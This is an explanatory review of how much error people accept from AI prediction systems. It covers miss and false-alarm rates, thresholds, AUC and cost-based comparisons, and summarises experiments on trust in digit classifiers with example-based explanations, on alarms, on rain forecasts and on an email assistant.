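# What error rate people accept from an AI prediction system, and how it depends on the task and on explanations

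## Error rates, kinds of error and what "acceptable" can mean

AI prediction systems sort cases, for example telling loan applicants who will repay from those who will default, cancerous moles from harmless ones, or a handwritten 4 from a handwritten 9. All of them make mistakes, and a system's error rate is the share of its predictions that are wrong. How high an error rate people will accept is a practical question for the firms that build these systems, and recently it has become a legal one too. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, such as diagnostic devices and some law enforcement tools, but it sets no number (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). Researchers have tried to get a number from the public. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) took up the question in *Play MNIST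 For Me!* after an earlier experiment in which explanations did not increase people's trust in a program that misread 20% of the handwritten digits they were shown.

Whether people should be content with a system that is wrong one time in twenty depends a good deal on which cases it gets wrong.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

If a screening system tests 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a disease, the base rate (how common the predicted event is among all the cases examined) is 2%. The system can fail to flag a sick person, which is a miss (or false negative), or flag a healthy one, which is a false alarm (or false positive). If it misses 5% of the sick people and flags 5% of the healthy ones, it misses 1 sick person, finds the other 19, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 healthy people. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the system is 95% accurate, but only 19 of its 68 flags are right.

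Each of the usual measures takes its share from a different group of people:

| Measure | Share of which cases | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | all cases that the system gets wrong | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Sensitivity, or recall | real cases that the system flags | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Specificity | non-cases that the system leaves unflagged | 931 of 980 (95%) |
| Precision | flags that are right | 19 of 68 (28%) |

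Unlike the other measures, precision depends on the base rate. If 300 of the 1,000 people were sick, the same system would find 285 of them and wrongly flag 35 of the healthy, so 89% of its flags would be right. When a condition is rare, even a useless system can have high accuracy. A system that never flagged anybody in the original example would make only 20 errors, fewer than the screener. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app that claims to detect melanoma, a rare skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". They point out that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population.

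Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked a representative sample of Germans how many errors they would accept from a credit score, then applied the answers to 1,000 people, of whom 21 default within a year. On average, respondents wanted the system to catch 20 of the 21 and would accept 58 false alarms among the other 979. At those averages, about three in four of the people flagged would be people who pay their debts, which probably few respondents had in mind.

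Error rates are also harder to measure when the output is text, because someone must first decide what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) counted mistakes by three AI scribes (programs that write up medical consultations) and found errors in 28% of notes under one standard of review and in 97% of the same notes under another.

### Moving the threshold

Most prediction systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer real cases but raise more false alarms. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If doctors act on an estimated risk of 50% or more, the model has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 90%. Acting at 10% or more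 raises sensitivity to 97% but lowers specificity to 70%, so ADNEX has no single sensitivity. The manufacturer's default threshold can also be a poor choice. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* reports that lowering one dental program's threshold from 0.50 to 0.09 raised the share of missed root canals that the software found from 69.6% to 97.5%, while specificity fell from 99.6% to 88.5%.

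Researchers use the AUC, or "area under the curve", to compare systems without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A system that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

A simple model connects the AUC to the two kinds of error. Imagine the scores of all non-cases as a bell curve and the scores of all real cases as a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. Where the curves overlap, no threshold can separate them cleanly. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). Now draw one real case and one non-case at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is d′ on average, and because it combines the scatter of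 two independent draws, its standard deviation is √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A d′ of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level. In *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, Irwin and Hautus (2015) work out a case in which a d′ of 0.752 gives an AUC of 0.702. A d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

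The screening system above, with 5% misses and 5% false alarms, needs a d′ of about 3.3, which is an AUC of 0.99. Few real systems come near that, and still only 28% of its flags are right. Now raise its threshold until just 1% of healthy people set it off. In the bell-curve model it then raises 10 false alarms and misses 3 of the 20 sick people, so that 17 of its 27 flags are right. Its error rate over all cases has dropped from 5% to 1.3% with no improvement in the underlying system, and two more sick people go home undiagnosed. For a more ordinary AUC, take the 0.81 that the German credit agency Schufa reports for its score. In the same model, with the threshold midway between the peaks, such a score would miss 27% of defaulters and wrongly flag 27% of everyone else. (Real scores seldom form two neat bells of equal width, so these figures are approximate.)

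Some textbooks call an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable" and one over 0.9 "excellent". Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), in *Ready to ROC?*, advise against these labels because they don't depend on what the system is for. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, say more bluntly that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful. The AUC doesn't reflect the base rate or the harm done by each kind of error.

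### Four ways to measure what people accept

The most direct method is to ask people for the highest error rate they would accept. Rebitschek and colleagues had interviewers ask people to imagine 100 people who are actually insolvent and say how many of them, at most, the Schufa could mistakenly pass as solvent. A matching question covered false alarms. Across four tasks, the answers averaged roughly 5% to 7%. This method gives a percentage that researchers can compare between tasks and collect from a representative sample. But respondents give up nothing by being strict, and the separate questions let them demand few misses and few false alarms at once, when any real system has to accept more of one to reduce the other. Van Calster and colleagues see the same problem in a doctor's demand for "at least 90% sensitivity", which sounds reasonable but could require very different thresholds depending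 on the base rate and the specificity.

Researchers can instead describe a system's performance in full and ask people to rate it. In *How Good is 85%?* (2015), Kay, Patel and Kientz gave people counts instead of percentages. In one scenario, a home electricity monitor recognises 8 of 10 uses of the clothes dryer, attributes the other 2 to different appliances, and twice reports the dryer when something else was running. People then rated on a seven-point scale whether they would find that accuracy acceptable. Each application came in 16 combinations of precision and recall, so the ratings show how people weigh one kind of error against the other, which a single maximum error rate cannot show. The weakness of this method is that people are rating a system they have never used. When Kay and colleagues compared ratings of weather forecasts that people really used with ratings of hypothetical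 forecasts, people rated the real ones more leniently at the same accuracy. Only 22 people took part in that comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is a reason to suspect that people are stricter in surveys than they would be with a system they used.

It is more realistic to have people watch a system work. Ford and colleagues showed people a series of digits classified by a program, with a set share of them wrong, and then asked how much they trusted the program. This design measures how people react to errors they have seen themselves, but it has two limits. First, trust can fall steadily as errors increase without ever reaching a point at which people would refuse the system, so the ratings don't give a maximum acceptable error rate unless the researcher chooses a cutoff. Second, people see few cases. In one of the experiments, the lowest error rate was 4% of 25 digits,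 which is a single mistake. Systems with error rates of 1% and 10% are about equally likely (one chance in five) to make exactly one mistake in 25 cases, so a viewer can't learn much about the long-run rate from that.

People's choices when something is at stake are the hardest test of what error rate they accept. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) let people bid for the use of an AI tool that would earn them $0.50 if it did the task correctly. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought a turn at the drawn price rather than at their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think a turn is worth. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed seven times in ten should bid 35 cents, because with a higher bid they might pay 40 cents, and with a lower one they might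 miss the chance to buy a turn for 30.

A bid costs money, so it is harder to dismiss than a survey answer. But it is also harder to interpret, because it depends on both a person's belief about the error rate and their taste for gambling. Nor does it give a natural cut-off for an acceptable error rate, since a tool that fails half the time is still a bargain at ten cents a use. Other experiments have people choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster. These are the main setting for research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm, often after seeing it err, even though it predicts better than the alternative.

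### What the errors cost

To call any of these tolerances too strict or too lax, one needs a standard that does not come from the respondents themselves. Decision theory offers one. Accept the system if the expected cost of its misses and false alarms, plus the cost of checking its work, is below that of the best alternative. For a base rate b, a miss rate m (the share of real cases missed) and a false-alarm rate f (the share of non-cases flagged), the expected cost per case is

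$$b\,m\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-b)\,f\,C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{checking}}$$

The first two terms are standard. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* also multiplies the cost of each error by the share of cases in which it occurs. The cost of checking is easy to forget. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models it as increasing with thoroughness, since a quick look catches obvious errors but the rest may need an independent recalculation or an expert. Redoing the work after the checker finds an error then takes more time.

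This example uses invented prices to compare the cost of errors made by the screening system with the cost of errors made by the staff who would otherwise do the job. A false alarm costs €100 in follow-up tests. The cost of a miss is how much worse missing a case is than catching it.

| Per 1,000 cases | System | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Error rate over all cases | 5% | 1.4% |
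| Cost of false alarms | €4,900 | €1,000 |
| Checking, or staff time | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| Total if a miss costs €500 | €6,400 | €5,000 |
| Total if a miss costs €5,000 | €10,900 | €23,000 |

If a miss costs €500, the staff are the better choice. If it costs €5,000, the system costs less than half as much as the staff, although it still makes more than three times as many errors. The system becomes the better choice at a little under €1,000 per miss. The 5% error rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether someone is right to reject the system.

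To weigh the errors of ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues used rough estimates of the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected one and 5% after an unnecessary operation. The threshold with the fewest errors is an estimated risk of 31%. Among 1,000 women of whom 410 have cancer, it produces about 49 misses and 89 false alarms. Weighing the errors by harm instead gives a threshold of 6%, which produces about 8 misses and 230 false alarms. That is about 100 more errors, but by these figures the number of women who die or fall severely ill drops from about 105 to about 80. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

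In office work, the harm from an error is often unknown, but one can calculate how much harm would cancel out the time a tool saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this for an experiment in which consultants tackled a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Without AI, they were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, they were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks, so using the model was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work. For a consultant's client, a wrong answer seems likely to do more harm than that.

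The benchmark requires someone to decide how bad each kind of error is, and informed people disagree. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries put the ADNEX threshold for advanced surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and at 40%, up to 1.5. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object on ethical grounds that any fixed rate for trading one error against the other assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which not everyone accepts. A total also hides who is harmed. A lender loses money when a credit score misses a defaulter, while a false alarm denies a reliable customer a loan.

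Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on what it is compared with. The usual comparison is the human baseline, the error rate of the people who do the task now, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that should mean the average practitioner or the best one. They think the answer also depends on the system's job. A melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups would have to beat dermatologists, but one that only backs up a general practitioner might not have to. Members of the public have rarely seen a measured baseline, so they compare an AI system's error rate with the one they believe doctors, drivers or bank clerks have.

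## Handwritten digits: trust at error rates from 3% to 60%, with and without explanations

Almost any adult can read handwritten digits with hardly a mistake, so people know from experience how well humans do the task and can see for themselves when a program gets a digit wrong. The errors are also easy to count. A program that reads a 6 as a 0 has both missed a 6 and raised a false alarm for a 0. Since neither mistake has consequences, researchers can use a single error rate, the share of displayed digits that the program misreads.

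Kenny, Quinn and Keane showed people 30 handwritten digits with a program's answers, 24 of them right and 6 wrong. Some people also got an explanation of each answer. The explanations didn't raise trust, and the researchers suspected that people found a 20% error rate unacceptable and had already given up on the program, so no explanation would have changed their minds. Ford and colleagues therefore varied the error rate in a follow-up at University College Dublin.

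### Explanation by example

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images that researchers often use to test classifiers. The program is a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise images from labelled examples. It stores what it learns as a large number of numerical weights, and a person can learn very little by looking at them. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes pairing the network with a second model that people can follow. The second model searches the network's training images for those most like the new image, and these serve as the explanation.

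The images should be alike in the respects that mattered to the network. Just before it answers, the network has reduced the image to a list of features, each with a strength. It scores each possible digit by multiplying every feature's strength by a weight for that digit and adding up the results, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. So the contribution of feature *i* to the answer is

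$$c_i = x_i\,w_i$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of the feature in this image and $w_i$ is its weight for the digit that the network chose. A feature that is strong in the image but irrelevant to the chosen digit has a weight near zero and hardly counts. The second model compares the new image's contributions with those of the training images and picks the three closest, which the user sees next to the digit and the program's answer. Most other methods of finding examples compare the feature strengths alone, according to Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*. Weighting them finds images that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons.

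Keane and Kenny give the example of a 6 that a network misclassifies as a 0. The answer looks absurd on its own, but it was reasonable given the nearest training images, which are zeros that look very much like cursive 6s.

An explanation of this kind always supports the program's answer, right or wrong, because the examples come from the class the network chose. It also doesn't quite show what caused the answer, because the method finds similar images but doesn't test whether the network would have answered differently without those images in its training data.

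### The two experiments

The first experiment had 165 participants and error rates of 3%, 30% and 60%. The second had 184 participants, who each saw 25 digits with 1, 3, 5 or 7 errors (4%, 12%, 20% or 28%). In both experiments, some participants saw three training images with each answer and others saw only the answer. They rated how correct individual answers were from 1 to 5, and also judged the program as a whole, including how correct, reasonable and trustworthy it was.

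In both experiments, people who saw explanations rated the program's errors as slightly more correct, for example 1.82 with explanations and 1.62 without. Both ratings are low enough to show that people could see the answers were wrong. Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), describes the explained errors as seeming "less incorrect", and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

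The more errors people saw, the less they trusted the program as a whole and the less correct and reasonable they found it. Explanations made no detectable difference to overall trust. The work began with the suspicion that explanations had failed to help at a 20% error rate only because that rate was too high. If that were true, they should have helped at 3% or 4%, so this result counts against it. The test was weak, though, because explanations changed how people rated errors, and at 3% and 4% each person saw only one error whose rating an explanation could change.

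*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) is the researchers' fuller account, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Its findings agree with those of the two experiments. People rated errors less harshly when they were given explanations, but explanations had no similar effect on their ratings of correct answers. Trust fell as people saw more errors.

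### Judging one answer and judging the program

Explanations improved people's opinion of the errors but didn't change their opinion of the program, perhaps because the improvement per error was so small. In a later experiment by the same group, people rated correctly read digits at 4.8 on average. If the program misreads one more digit, that digit's rating drops by 3 points to about 1.8, even with an explanation. Explaining an error raises its rating by only 0.2 points, so the program would have to explain about 15 errors to make up for one more. With 5 errors in 25 digits, explaining all of them raises the average rating by only 0.04 points. People may not form their trust by averaging, but if they do something similar, explanations would barely affect it.

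People who rate a single answer judge something that has already happened, while trusting the system partly means predicting whether its next answer will be right. Learning that a network misread a 6 because its training images included zeros that look like 6s makes the mistake easier to understand, but it also gives people a good reason to expect the same mistake again.

People who saw more errors trusted the program less, yet they rated each error as *more* correct. This may be because a single mistake among 24 right answers stands out, while someone who has already seen six is less shocked by the seventh. People who keep disagreeing with a program may also begin to doubt their own reading of untidy digits. Or the result may come from the choice of digits, since at the lowest error rates each person's average rests on a single misread digit, and a glaring one would pull it down. Ratings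 of individual errors are a poor guide to how many errors people will accept, because anyone relying on them alone would conclude that people grow more tolerant as a program gets worse.

### Is 4% a threshold?

Ford and colleagues conclude that people trust the classifier less as its error rate rises above 4%. Their experiments can't establish a maximum acceptable error rate for digit readers.

The main problem is that the lowest error rate in the second experiment was 4%. Without a group that saw no errors, we can't know whether trust had already dropped at 4%. The experiment would have produced the same pattern if trust fell steadily from the first error, with no threshold. The first experiment doesn't help, because it tested no error rates between 3% and 30%.

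The study also tested no error rate between 4% and 12%, so if trust drops suddenly at some point, that could be at 5% or at 11%. People saw one error at 4% and three at 12%, and nobody saw two.

The group also didn't ask participants what error rate they would accept, or whether they would use the program. It measures trust with a questionnaire recommended in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), in which people rate how far they agree with eight statements. One includes the sentence "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Anyone who has seen a single error should disagree with that, even if they would happily use the program. Another statement is that the tool can do the task better than a novice human user. A person who notices a misread digit has just outperformed the program, so people will tend to give this statement low ratings too, at error rates they might accept in a harder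 task. The questionnaire is also meant for people with considerable experience of a system, which 25 digits hardly provide.

Even a better questionnaire would measure only perceived trust, which *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes from the trust people demonstrate by relying on a system.

The errors also came from a network that is about 99% accurate, so the researchers had to collect them from several runs. Participants at the 28% level saw 7 errors in 25 digits, whereas the network would normally make 7 errors in about 700. Those errors were probably mostly on digits that are hard to read. A program that really misread 28% of digits would also get many clearly written ones wrong, and people would presumably trust it even less. The researchers tested only error rates higher than the network's own rate of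 about 1%.

People's skill at the task could shift the results in the opposite direction. Since everyone can read digits, a program that misreads 12% of them is plainly worse than the person judging it. The same error rate might look good in a task where people are wrong 20% of the time. So the results don't automatically apply to medical scans or credit scores, where most people can't check the answers.

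The two experiments show that people notice differences in error rate after seeing only a couple of dozen cases, and that they rate a program lower when it makes more errors. This is useful to know because people could have ignored a few errors in a task with nothing at stake. However, the experiments don't establish an error rate that a designer could aim for.

### Could explanations still raise tolerance?

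Ford and colleagues found no interaction between explanations and error rate for trust. That is, they found no evidence that the effect of explanations on trust depended on the error rate, as it would if explanations raised trust at 4% but not at 28%. Explanations could still change how many errors people accept.

Explanations can raise the error rate people tolerate even when there is no interaction between explanations and error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average trust falls from 4.0 at an error rate of 4% to 2.8 at 28%, or 0.05 points for each percentage point of errors. Suppose also that explanations add 0.2 points at every error rate, so there is no interaction. People with explanations would then trust a program that is wrong 16% of the time as much as people without them trust one that is wrong 12% of the time.

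Explanations had no detectable overall effect on trust, which is evidence against such a shift. But the researchers chose their sample sizes to detect a moderate effect, and this one would be small. If half of the 184 people in the second experiment saw explanations, and trust scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the experiment would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points.

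It is even harder to detect whether the effect of explanations depends on the error rate. An even split across two explanation conditions and four error rates leaves 23 people in each group. On the same assumptions, the effects at two particular error rates would have to differ by nearly a full point on the five-point scale for there to be an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiments make it unlikely that these explanations have a large effect on trust, but the effect could still be big enough to matter to a designer. Other researchers have varied both explanations and accuracy in tasks involving soldier detection, tweets and flat prices, but with a different kind of explanation.

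### Digits that people can't read

*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested how much the results depend on people's skill at the task by adding digits from Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. The 96 participants were native English speakers living in the United States, Britain or Ireland. Each judged 21 familiar digits and 21 Kannada digits, in separate blocks, after seeing a standard version of each digit. The program got 12 right and 9 wrong in each set of 21, an error rate of 43%. Every answer came with three training images.

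| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of errors (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct answers that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |

The last two rows leave out neutral ratings. With Kannada, people overlooked more than half of the errors and, on average, rated wrong answers slightly above the middle of the scale. Yet trust in the program did not differ significantly between the two scripts.

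People did not trust the program more with Kannada, even though they noticed fewer of its mistakes. Going by the shares in the table, they would have thought it wrong about 33% of the time with familiar digits and about 24% of the time with Kannada. The second figure includes some correct answers that they took for errors. The gap is small, and both figures are far above the range where a threshold was still possible after the earlier experiments, so trust may already have been low for both scripts. Being unsure of their own judgement could also have made people more cautious with Kannada, offsetting any trust gained from the unnoticed errors.

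The experiment therefore shows that expertise has a large effect on whether people see errors, but it can't show whether expertise makes them stricter about the errors they see. The researchers would have had to vary the error rate within each script to test that. Ford and Keane also conclude that the examples did not help people spot errors in Kannada. But everyone saw examples, so the experiment can't rule out that people would have done even worse without them.

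"Accept" is ambiguous in this result. A person can accept a 43% error rate because they think it is good enough for the purpose, or because they believe the real rate is much lower. With familiar digits, people see an error rate close to the one the researchers set. In most real uses of AI prediction, users are more like English speakers reading Kannada digits, who can't easily tell which predictions are wrong.

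### Examples that hide errors and examples that expose them

If people can't judge an answer for themselves, examples chosen to support it can make a wrong answer look right. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, showed people the images that a classifier treated as most similar to a given picture. This helped people predict the classifier's answer, but there were signs that it also influenced how they classified the picture themselves. Highlighting can mislead people too. In one test in *HIVE* (2021), people saw bird pictures with highlighting on the areas that had influenced a classifier's answer, and they believed 67% of its wrong answers, compared with 72% of its right ones.

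*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) compared two ways of choosing examples in a second Kannada experiment, with 98 people and an error rate of 50%. One group saw the usual nearest neighbours, which resemble the digit in question. The other saw typical specimens of the digit that the program had named, so a misread digit looked out of place next to them. People who saw typical specimens rated errors as less correct (2.49 against 2.83), rated correct answers about the same, and were quicker. Trust in the program again did not differ significantly between the groups.

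The early finding that errors seem more correct when they are explained probably depends on showing people the examples most likely to excuse the mistake. It is not a general effect of explanations, or even of explanation by example. An explanation that helps people see errors could well make them less tolerant of a system, which would be an improvement if the system is bad.

In a bird experiment by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, 60 people judged whether a classifier had named the species in a picture correctly. The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures. People who saw five examples of the named species rejected 22% of the wrong answers, while people who saw one example from each of the five likeliest species rejected 49%. The second group also rejected more of the right answers, 20% compared with 9%, but their overall accuracy was still higher, at 65% compared with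 55%.

That gain depends on the classifier being wrong half the time, as it was in the experiment. On the full set of test pictures it was wrong only 11.4% of the time. If people rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates there, the results for 1,000 pictures would look like this:

| Per 1,000 pictures, 114 of them misclassified | Examples of the named species | Examples of five likely species |
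|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 25 | 56 |
| Right answers rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Correct judgements by the user | 832 | 763 |

The explanation that was better for catching errors would now make people less accurate overall. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 886 times out of 1,000, more often than either group. People might become less suspicious if they met fewer errors. If they stayed as suspicious, those who saw five species would think the classifier wrong in 235 cases out of 1,000, about twice the true number. Those who saw only the named species would think it wrong in 105 cases, which is close to the true number, but the classifier would have labelled most of those pictures correctly.

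## Home alarms, rain forecasts and meeting requests: which kind of error people tolerate

Misreading a digit has no consequences, so the digit experiments could count all mistakes alike. With a home alarm, the kind of mistake matters more, because missing a burglary is much worse than sending a needless text message. Kay and colleagues built the first survey tool for measuring how people weigh these two kinds of error. They were prompted by a system that recognised household appliances from electrical noise and was right 85% to 90% of the time. A follow-up project needed several years and new hardware to reach 94%, but nobody knew whether users would have been content with 85%.

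### Sixteen versions of the same alarm

In each scenario, 10 real events occur during a period of use, and people read how many the system recognised and how many times it reported an event that didn't happen. Recall and precision each take four values, roughly 50%, 66%, 83% and 100%, which makes the 16 combinations. In the worst one, the system recognises 5 of the 10 events and raises 5 false alarms. People judge the accuracy and also rate whether the system would be useful and whether they would start using it within six months.

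Fifty people took part, recruited through word of mouth, university mailing lists and Facebook. Twenty-six rated three applications: the electricity monitor, a phone app that shows which room a colleague is in, and an alarm that recognises household members and texts the owner when a stranger comes in alone. The other 24 rated the same alarm and a version that calls the police instead. The survey was long (144 questions for anyone with three applications), and 14 people gave up before the end.

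### The weight on precision

To summarise the ratings, Kay and colleagues combined precision P and recall R into one score:

$$G = P^{\alpha}\,R^{1-\alpha}$$

The weight α ranges from 0, where people care only about recall, to 1, where they care only about precision. At 0.5 the two count equally. For each application, the researchers looked for the α that best predicted which scenarios people would rate as acceptable. They also tried two other ways of averaging precision and recall, including the one behind the F1 score, which developers commonly use to evaluate classifiers. The formula above was the most probable of the three, at 81%.

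| Application | α |
|---|---|
| Alarm that sends a text message | 0.36 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| Location tracker | 0.49 |
| Alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |

Suppose strangers enter a house 10 times. A sensitive detector reports all 10 entries and raises 5 false alarms, so its recall is 1 and its precision is about 0.66. A selective detector raises no false alarms but reports only about two thirds of the entries, so its precision is 1 and its recall is about 0.66. If the alarm sends a text, the sensitive detector scores 0.66^0.36 = 0.86 and the selective one scores 0.66^0.64 = 0.77. If the alarm calls the police, the sensitive detector scores 0.80 and the selective one scores 0.82.

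With each extra 0.01 of G, the odds that a person found the accuracy acceptable typically rose by about 20%. So if half of all people accepted the selective text alarm, about 85% would accept the sensitive one. The preference for the selective police alarm is much weaker. If half accepted the sensitive version, about 59% would accept the selective one, and given the data, there is a 19% chance that people actually prefer the sensitive version.

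The two alarms have the same sensor and make the same mistakes, so the difference between them must come from what happens after the alarm goes off. A false alarm that brings a police car to the door is a bigger nuisance than one that makes a phone buzz. But the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks in the table. The text alarm's α of 0.36 combines two groups, with 0.30 among people who didn't see the police version and 0.42 among those who did. In the group that rated both alarms, the difference was about 0.12, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.22.

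It would be easy to read an α near 0.5 as meaning that people find a miss and a false alarm equally bad. But precision and recall are shares of different groups of cases, and an extra miss lowers both of them, because the system loses a right flag as well. Take a police alarm that catches 8 of 10 strangers and raises 2 false alarms, which gives it a G of 0.80. One more false alarm lowers G to 0.76, and one more miss lowers it to 0.74. For small changes, one extra miss does as much damage as this many extra false alarms:

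$$\frac{1}{\alpha P} - 1$$

At a precision of 80%, that comes to 2.5 false alarms for the text alarm, about 1.6 for the electricity monitor and the location tracker, and 1.4 for the police alarm. So people appear to have minded a miss somewhat more than a false alarm in all four applications, including the one where α favours precision.

The survey covers only systems whose flags are right at least half the time, which is a narrow range for a burglar alarm. If a stranger enters a house once in ten years and the alarm sends one false text a year, its precision is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Many owners would probably put up with one needless text a year. We can't check this with the survey, because it included no alarm with such low precision. Kay and colleagues also left out how often the alarm rightly stays silent, which they doubted would mean much to users.

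A classifier may be good enough for one product and not for another. Kay and colleagues imagine a sensor that detects which appliances are running. A few false reports would hardly matter to someone looking for the device that drives up the electricity bill. But if a parent used the same sensor to enforce a limit on television, false reports could start a family argument.

### Rain forecasts that people had used

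Kay and colleagues also tested whether people's ratings of imaginary systems predict their ratings of real ones. They chose rain forecasts because people regularly experience forecast errors without knowing the exact error rate. Twenty-two people named the weather apps and websites they used and rated how acceptable the rain forecasts had been over the past 30 days and the past year. With a year of forecasts and rainfall data for Seattle, the researchers could calculate how accurate the services had been. Each person then rated how acceptable one of their own services would be at various other levels of accuracy in a month with 15 rainy days.

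The researchers' model used a person's ratings of imaginary forecasts to predict that person's rating of a real one, with an average error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Guessing the median rating for everybody gave an average error of 1.09 points. The model's error was about 15% lower, a modest improvement, but there was little room for a larger one because nearly everyone found their real forecasts acceptable.

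People rated real forecasts more leniently than imaginary ones. In the model, this difference was equivalent to raising G by 0.12 when they rated the past 30 days and by 0.29 when they rated the past year. The same people rated the same services both times, so the size of the difference is clearly unreliable, though its direction is better established. Ratings of real forecasts also changed less with accuracy than ratings of imaginary ones, so people seem to react less to errors than they expect to.

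There are several possible reasons for the gap. People who disliked a forecast had presumably switched to another, so most of those surveyed were probably content with theirs. People also forget errors or never notice them, while a written scenario lists every one. A scenario also offers little to judge apart from accuracy. Ratings of acceptable accuracy and of usefulness were almost perfectly correlated for imaginary forecasts (0.98), but only weakly for real ones (0.37), where things like convenience also count. The answer scales also had different labels in the two parts, which could have contributed to the gap.

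If the gap is general, every survey about hypothetical systems makes people look stricter than they would be as users. The gap may be smaller for systems that people can't abandon. The Germans who stated error ceilings for credit scoring can't drop a credit agency as they would a weather app. Comparisons within a survey should be more reliable than absolute levels, because a gap that lowers all ratings equally doesn't change which application people are strictest about or which kind of error they mind more. Kay and colleagues likewise recommend using α to decide how to tune a classifier, but say that the actual level of acceptance is unknown until people have used the system.

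At a precision of 80%, the α of 0.46 for rain means that one missed rainy day is as bad as 1.7 false forecasts of rain, even though the value looks almost neutral. When the researchers asked people directly, 88% likewise thought it worse to get rain after a dry forecast than to stay dry after a forecast of rain.

### An email assistant that is wrong half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, had people work with a system before they rated it. The system was an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. Clicking on a highlight brings up a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. When the assistant misses a request, the user has to spot it and type in the date and time. People in a pretest expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to disappoint most people.

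They made two versions, one prone to false alarms and one to misses, and gave each participant one version to help with 20 emails. Of the 400 people they recruited, 325 passed the attention checks.

| | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting requests among the 20 emails | 7 | 13 |
| Requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Recall | 71% | 38% |
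| Precision | 38% | 71% |
| Accuracy as people perceived it | 71% | 58% |
| Average acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Acceptance here is the average of five ratings of whether people would use the assistant, would recommend it, and found it helpful, productive or annoying. People preferred the version with more false alarms. The researchers had expected the opposite, because many designers believe that visible mistakes are the ones that annoy users.

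Kocielnik and colleagues explain this by how much work it takes to recover from each error. A user can quickly ignore a wrong highlight, but recovering from a missed request takes careful reading and manual work. This fits the two home alarms, where people became less willing to put up with false alarms once each one brought the police. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because their study didn't vary how much work an error caused.

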